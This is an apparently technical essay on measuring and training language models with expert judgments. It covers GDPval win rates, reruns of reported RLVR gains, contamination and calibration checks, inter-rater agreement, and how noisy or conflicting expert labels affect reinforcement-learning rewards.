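Experts can also rate how bad a loss is, which a win rate doesn't measure. Another group of experts rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, and most often called them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of these deliverables as either bad or catastrophic, and roughly 3% as catastrophic, which includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 loses about 60% of its comparisons, nearly 2% of its output is catastrophic, and that could matter more to an employer than several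 points of win rate.

According to the written explanations, GPT-5 was strong on accuracy and lost mainly through formatting errors, while Claude did well on appearance but more often failed to follow instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and black-square artifacts, which had affected more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. Its win rate rose by only 5 points, so a large improvement in a measurable stand-in can bring only a modest one in the experts' overall judgment. Similarly, on a different set of office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating for presentation but came behind Fable 5 overall, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

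The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified. A model gets one attempt at each task and can't ask questions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out context, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes work that depends on conversation or tacit knowledge, and much of what a software maintainer knows about a project is tacit.

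Experts are expensive, so some evaluations replace them with a model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare work on GDPval tasks with the expert reference. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample too small to estimate its reliability precisely. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output. A model judge should therefore come from a different model family than the policy.

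### Which gains from verifiable rewards survive a recount

Even the checkable part of quality is easy to mismeasure. Tu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works, but many reported gains in reasoning are provisional because the reported results don't separate them from effects of the evaluation.

One such effect is the number of attempts. *Pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, that happens with probability:

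$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem 20% of the time and the trained model solves it 40% of the time. With eight independent attempts each, their chances of solving it at least once are 83% and 98%. Comparing eight attempts by the trained model with one by the base model would therefore show 98% against 20%, and most of that gap comes from the extra attempts.

Tu and colleagues reran published models with the same prompts and verifier, averaging over 32 single attempts per problem. These are some of their results, in percent:

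| Model | Test | Reported | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 |

Open-RS3 scored a third lower in the rerun than reported. But the rerun score was higher in 6 of the 14 comparisons, and the average drop was only about 2 points. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The table is therefore better evidence that single scores are unreliable than that they are all inflated.

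Another concern is *contamination*, where test problems were already in the training data. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a problem and checked whether they could continue to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58% of MATH-500, an older test, but for none of AIME 2025. A small Llama 3 model scored 2.8% and 0%. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama on factual questions, so they aren't simply better at completing cut-off text. This matters because many of the experiments in the earlier sections train Qwen models and test them on mathematics.

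The third check is calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. Tu and colleagues measured it on factual questions that all the compared models attempted:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
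|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning traces | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The 14B models became more overconfident after either kind of training, but R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3. Verifiable rewards therefore do not always lead to overconfidence.

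Defenders of RLVR have some good answers. The published rerun covers the trained models but doesn't compare each one with the model it started from, so it shows that scores changed but not how much of each gain disappeared. In the contamination test, the AIME problems are much harder than most of MATH-500 and the Llama model is small, both of which could lower scores even without memorization. Contamination also helps the base model, so a gain over that model may still be real, unless training mainly taught the policy to recall answers it had already seen.

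They could also argue that a gain counts even if the base model would have found the answer in 64 attempts. A user usually wants one answer, and on a hard-to-score task nobody has a complete check for picking the best of 64, so a policy that gets it right the first time is more useful. Some research that Tu and colleagues cite also reports that prolonged training finds solutions that sampling from the base model does not.

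A fair comparison still requires matched budgets. If RLVR gets eight attempts and SFT gets one, the result doesn't show which training method was better.

### A minimal evaluation for a partly checkable task

For a model that fixes bugs in real projects, a reasonable minimum would look like this:

| Report | On | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with one attempt, and with several | New bugs from projects absent from training | Stricter tests than those used in training |
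| Distribution of edit sizes, next to the human one | The same bugs | A program |
| Wins, ties and losses against the merged fix | A random sample of those bugs, including failed patches | Maintainers who don't know which patch is which |
| Severity of the losses | The patches that lost | Maintainers who didn't make the first comparison |
| Wins, ties and losses again | All the bugs | A model from another family, with several prompts and both orders |
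| Entropy and TVD of labeled features | Several patches per bug | A fixed labeling scheme, spot-checked by people |

The bugs should be more recent than the model's training data. The starting model, the SFT model and the model trained on the verifier alone all need the same evaluation with the same number of attempts. Without the verifier-only model, nobody can tell whether the demonstrations helped. Each training method also needs at least three runs with different seeds.

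The maintainers' sample should include failed patches because each method fails on different bugs. If the comparison covers only passing patches, a model that solves just the easy bugs could look better than one that also solves hard ones. With 200 comparisons per model, a win rate of 22% can be clearly distinguished from 35%, but distinguishing 22% from 25% would take about 3,000. If the budget covers only 200, it's better to use them on the two models whose difference matters most and rely on the model judge for the rest, after checking its verdicts against the maintainers' on bugs both have judged.

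## How reliable the signals are when experts disagree

Two maintainers can read the same patch and give different verdicts. The reason for the disagreement matters if an evaluation or training reward uses those verdicts to decide which patches are good.

Two maintainers may disagree about a patch because one made a *slip*, such as overlooking the line that breaks the build, and would answer differently if asked again. They may also have read an *ambiguous criterion* differently. When a form asks whether the patch is small, one may count changed lines and the other changed files. Or they may hold *different standards* that are both defensible. Some maintainers want a bug fix to touch nothing else, while others expect the contributor to tidy the surrounding code.

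A second look can catch a slip, and a clearer form can define "small", but neither will change a maintainer's standards. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish slips from firm standards, because someone who slips will sometimes give a different answer the second time. Experts can contradict themselves surprisingly often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

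### Agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It looks impressive whenever one verdict is common, since two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

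Suppose two maintainers review 100 patches. Both approve 60, both reject 20, and each approves 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%, and each approves 70%. If they had approved patches at random at that rate, both would have approved 49% and both would have rejected 9%, so chance agreement is 58%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The two reviewers' 80% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had approved 90% of the patches, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of about −0.11.

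Kappa measures only how much raters differ. It can't separate slips from standards, and two raters who share a misreading get a perfect score.

### How often experts agree

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed 60,896 of the marks in HealthBench, where physicians judged whether a model's answer met a criterion, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports a higher kappa of 0.512 between two physicians.

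Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test in law and finance in *PRBench*. Two experts and several model judges graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare two pieces of work instead of checking criteria. They recorded 1 if an expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores.

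| Benchmark | Experts with each other | Model judges with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | GPT-4.1: macro-F1 of 0.709 |
| PRBench | Kappa 0.589, macro-F1 0.813 | Kappa 0.535 to 0.605, macro-F1 0.765 to 0.802 |
| GDPval | 70.8% agreement | GPT-5-based grader: 65.7% |

The GDPval agreement figures look better than they are because a tie earns half credit against a win or a loss. If 40% of verdicts were wins for the model, 15% ties and 45% losses, two experts guessing independently at those rates would score 51% agreement. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score 57.5%, only about 8 points below the automated grader.

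Model judges agree with experts nearly as much as experts agree with each other on all three benchmarks, and two of PRBench's judges have a slightly higher kappa with the experts than the experts have with each other. Matching the agreement between experts is a weak standard when the experts themselves disagree. On English HealthBench cases that overlap with its own, *JHealthBench-L* found that graders agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with each other (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). These figures also come from answers that no policy has optimized against the judge, and training can widen the gap between judge and experts, as it did with GPT-4o-mini in the rubric experiments.

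When a rubric combines several criteria into one score, disagreements about single criteria add up. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. That is more than twice the gain on HealthBench from training with the strong rubric judge. Averaging over thousands of answers removes much of the random part of this difference, but a GRPO group has only a handful of answers.

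### What the physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations for uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, close to the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. So doctors can agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled, provided they know enough about the patient. A benchmark can include that information, but the benefit would be limited because these tags explain only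 about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The remaining disagreement could come from one-off mistakes or from physicians' personal standards, and the data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Personal standards may explain some of it. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed in their analysis for each physician to apply each criterion differently, about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criteria was attributed to those individual differences instead. A physician may, for example, be strict about emergency referrals and lenient about hedging without being stricter overall.

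Akyürek and colleagues, by contrast, report that when an independent expert reviewed the finished PRBench rubrics, the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. More of the disagreement therefore seems to come from applying criteria than from choosing them. But approving a colleague's list is easier than writing one, and a reviewer may accept criteria she would not have included herself.

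### Disagreement as noise

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to assume that each output really is good or bad and that raters sometimes report the wrong verdict. Let $r^*$ be the true verdict and $\tilde r$ the reported one, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. With a false positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^-$, a good output earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is the *signal factor*, also known as Youden's index:

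$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a share $q$ of a GRPO group is good, the group's average reward is $\rho^+ + Jq$. Subtracting it gives the average advantages:

$$A_{\text{good}} = J(1-q), \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -Jq$$

A perfect rater would give $1-q$ and $-q$, so noise multiplies the signal by $J$. In the earlier group with two good patches out of eight, a rater who accepts 10% of bad patches and rejects 20% of good ones has a $J$ of 0.7. The advantages shrink from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.525 and −0.175. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

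*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what this does over a whole training run. In its simplified model, $p$ is the probability that the policy writes a bad output, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. If $J$ is above zero, bad outputs disappear, and noise only affects how quickly. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is below zero, it gets worse.

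One can estimate $J$ from agreement under the strong assumption that two raters err independently and equally often in both directions. If each errs with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals $(1+J^2)/2$. HealthBench's 77.5% agreement then implies an error rate of about 13% and a $J$ of about 0.74, which would be plenty for training.

Published error rates can't always be used directly to calculate $J$, which requires the share of *bad* outputs that a rater accepts and the share of *good* ones that it rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues list a false positive figure of 10.3% and a false negative figure of 6.8% for GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics, but both are shares of all criteria. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.83. If the panel had marked 30% of the criteria as met, however, the rates needed for $J$ would be 14.7% and 22.7%, and $J$ would be 0.63.

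### Flipping the rewards on purpose

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much random error in the reward a policy can tolerate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 started near 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

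Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a $J$ of 0.2, so the average push toward correct answers was a fifth of the normal one, yet the loss was under four points. Most of the improvement evidently came from bringing out reasoning that Qwen had learned in pretraining, since the model also peaked at 70.21% when Lv and colleagues checked no answers and rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to". The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how well a policy can learn something new from bad labels.

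Llama-3.1-8B, which has weaker reasoning to bring out, did much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds, across several tasks, that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well the model already fits the task. The Llama result may be more relevant to a company that wants to teach a model its own unusual standards.

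Lv and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, using reward models of different accuracy. They compared the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model to the one trained with a 75% accurate model. The first policy's wins exceeded its losses by 4% of comparisons, a very small margin for 200 prompts. The policy trained with a 65% accurate model was clearly worse.

The harm from flipped rewards also depends on which ones are flipped together. In coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A likely reason is that when all eight patches for a bug are broken, flipping the whole group gives every patch a reward of 1 and leaves every advantage at zero, whereas flipping one patch makes it the only apparent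 success, with an advantage of +2.65. By the same logic, one expert should grade all the answers to a prompt. If she is lenient with all of them, subtracting the average removes her leniency, whereas eight experts with different habits would create differences unrelated to the answers.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, also tested the prediction from the sign of $J$ on natural errors. It trained three families of models on unit tests that accept some wrong programs but still favor right ones. As predicted, the accepted errors did not spread. The theory also predicts that they should die out, but they declined in only one family.

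The evidence against this optimism comes from errors that look plausible. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) revisits a claim that a model can learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys. The supposedly wrong answers came from a language model, and Bridgewater's researchers found that 16% of them were right. With those removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 9% less accurate than when trained on clean labels, and less accurate than when rewarded only for formatting. With half the labels wrong, all five GRPO variants they tried lost more than 5% on at least one test.

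An expert who misjudges a case will usually choose a believable wrong answer, so her errors are probably not random. If they also follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce, they become systematic false positives, and a positive $J$ does not protect against them.

### More raters, fewer errors

Suppose three raters judge every output, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

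$$3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, and $J$ rises from 0.60 to about 0.79. With five raters, the error rate would fall to 5.8%.

Requiring all three raters to approve, as the panel of frontier judges did in the rubric study, accepts only 0.8% of bad outputs but rejects 48.8% of good ones. $J$ therefore falls to 0.50, below that of a single rater. This rule may be acceptable when false positives are the main worry, but it is a poor default for a training reward.

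Raters who make the same mistakes add much less. Suppose that on half of the cases something in the text misleads all three raters or none of them, and that on the other half they err independently. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on $0.5\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.104 = 15.2\%$ of cases. A common approximation for $n$ raters with an average correlation of $c$ between their errors is:

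$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Under this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. Human experts who trained at the same hospital presumably also make correlated judgments to some degree.

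Raters can also combine their judgments through discussion. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* had a balanced F1 of 0.756 with each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 with the adjudicated labels. Adjudication works well when a rater has overlooked something, because they can usually see it once a colleague points it out.

### When there is no single truth

Suppose that 60% of a project's maintainers want minimal fixes, 40% want the surrounding code tidied as well, and all of them apply their preference without error. Half of the patches they review are minimal and half are tidied, so each maintainer approves half. Two maintainers picked at random agree only if they share a preference, which happens $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time, so kappa is 0.04. Their agreement is barely above chance, even though each maintainer would give the same verdicts a month later.

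Adding raters won't resolve the disagreement. If 60% of maintainers prefer the minimal fix, a majority vote of three will favor it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 will favor it about 98% of the time. That convergence is useful when raters make random errors, but here it turns a 60–40 split into a near-certain label and treats the other 40% of maintainers as mistaken.

The calculation with $J$ has the same problem. Measured against the minimal-fix standard, 60% of the maintainers have a $J$ of 1 and the others have −1, for an average of 0.2. If a random maintainer grades each group, the rewards look like those in the Qwen experiment with 40% of the questions flipped. A policy that overcomes this disagreement as if it were noise learns to write minimal fixes, which 40% of the maintainers don't want.

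### What each method learns from two schools

Demonstrations from such a project would mix both styles. Suppose 60% are minimal and 40% tidied, nothing in the prompt indicates which style the maintainer prefers, and training works perfectly. The next table gives the target share of minimal fixes under each method. These shares are inferences from the training objectives, and no experiment has confirmed them on this task.

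| Method | Minimal fixes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | Matching the mix makes the demonstrations most probable |
| Discriminator | 60% | Whichever style the policy overuses scores lower |
| Pairwise critic with a tie option | about 55% to 65% | Within this range the critic declares a tie |
| Majority-vote rubric | 100% | The majority's style always earns more |

For SFT, let $s$ be the share of minimal fixes the policy produces. The objective, $0.6\log s + 0.4\log(1-s)$, is highest at $s=0.6$, so the policy learns the project's overall mix of styles. But if it picks a style at random for each maintainer, it chooses the one they dislike $0.6\times 0.4 + 0.4\times 0.6 = 48\%$ of the time. A small model might also switch styles within a single patch.

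A discriminator leads to the same mix because it gives lower scores to whichever style the policy overuses, as in the earlier example with small edits and rewrites. This only works if the policy sometimes writes a tidied patch. In the story experiment, VARL's outputs stayed more varied than RLVR's, which mildly supports the prediction.

VARL's gate changes the balance between styles if one is harder to get right. Suppose minimal fixes pass the tests 65% of the time and tidied ones 40%. Training should settle where both styles receive the same average reward. According to the formula for the best discriminator, this happens when about 82% of the passing patches are minimal. The minority style loses half its share only because its patches fail more often.

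If the policy overuses minimal fixes, the tidied patch in a mixed pair is more likely to be the expert's, and a pairwise critic such as RARO's learns to choose it. RARO's critic scores higher by declaring a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%, so it doesn't correct small imbalances. A real critic also starts as a language model that may favor one school before it sees any demonstrations. If the critic's task were to choose the *better* patch, as a preference judge does, the policy would do best by always writing in the style the critic chose more often.

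Writing a rubric by majority vote removes the minority school before training starts. It can also produce a standard that nobody holds. Suppose a one-line fix could come with a new test and a renamed variable, each of which adds six lines, and three maintainers vote on three criteria:

| Criterion | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes fewer than ten lines | yes | yes | no | yes |
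| Adds a test | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Renames the unclear variable | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each maintainer's wishes can be met individually. Ana and Ben would each accept a 7-line patch, and Chloe would accept a 13-line one. But no patch can provide all three things the majority wants.

Often the best remedy is to say which standard applies. A project can state its policy on tidying in the prompt and label the demonstrations the same way. Akyürek and colleagues similarly encouraged people writing legal questions to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. Two lawyers who disagree about a contract may both be right if one is applying Texas law and the other French law. Such labels treat a conflict between standards as missing context, which the HealthBench data suggest is easier to fix. They don't help when the schools of thought have no names or when one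 answer has to serve both.

### Keeping the whole spread of ratings

Dataset builders can keep every expert's verdict instead of choosing one. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this for evaluation because it distinguishes a model that is wrong from one that agrees with the minority. If 40% of physicians accept an answer, a benchmark could report that percentage rather than only marking the answer as a failure.

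Training on the spread of expert judgments is harder. *The Judgment Paradox*, a self-published paper, proposes storing each expert's judgment and reasoning and classifying the disagreement. It recommends supervised fine-tuning on this data, arguing that the structure of reinforcement learning works against calibrated uncertainty about contested questions.

That claim holds when each output has a fixed score. Suppose the reward for a patch is the share of maintainers who would approve it, 0.6 for a minimal fix and 0.4 for a tidied one. This reward reflects the maintainers' disagreement, but, as with the win rate for stories, its average is highest when every output is the kind that scores best. The policy therefore ends up writing only minimal fixes, as it would after a majority vote. The claim is too broad, however, because a discriminator's score, which is not fixed, is also a reinforcement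 learning reward and favors the 60–40 mix.

A reward could also favor answers that both schools accept. If each patch earned the lower of the two schools' approval rates, a minimal fix and a tidied one would both earn 0, while a patch that puts the fix and the cleanup in separate commits might earn close to 1. This approach is untested and requires knowing which school each rater belongs to, and some disputes have no answer that both schools would accept.

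### Training on one firm's judgment

In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), researchers at Bridgewater, the hedge fund behind the noisy-label study, describe how they trained a model on expert labels. The six tasks are small parts of an investor's daily work, such as deciding whether a news article is relevant or where the boilerplate in an email begins.

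An ambiguous criterion caused part of the difficulty. News of a small company going public is financially relevant, but a macroeconomic investor has little use for it. Models did better once the experts replaced the yes-or-no question with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Better instructions and changes like this one raised frontier models' accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%.

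The researchers first bought training labels from vendors whose staff were not experts. Many of the labels were wrong, and models trained on them did poorly. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and ran it on the same documents. An expert decided each case where the model's answer differed from the vendor's label.

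This is an efficient way to find random errors, because a model can't easily learn them. It works less well for systematic errors. If the vendors always marked articles about geopolitics as relevant, the model would learn to do the same, and no expert would see those articles because the model and the vendors would agree.

The policy, Qwen3-235B, scored 44.8% before training and 73.5% after ordinary GRPO on the cleaned labels. The final recipe reached 84.7%, with 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model. It alternated batches from different tasks, changed the loss, and penalized the policy for drifting from its best earlier checkpoint. Removing any one of these changes lowered the score by 10 to 12.5 points. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same recipe on the vendors' original labels, so it doesn't show how much the experts' corrections contributed.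 The figures also come from the companies' internal evaluation (The Decoder, *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*).

Bridgewater could largely avoid choosing between competing schools because it wanted a model of its own investors' taste. But those investors may not all agree either, and the post describes only disagreements between the model and the vendors' labels. The post claims expert-level judgment but doesn't report how often two experts chose the same label. If they agree on 85% of documents, the model is about as good as a colleague. If they agree on 97%, the model makes roughly five times as many mistakes as a colleague would. Having two investors label the same few hundred documents would show how often they agree.
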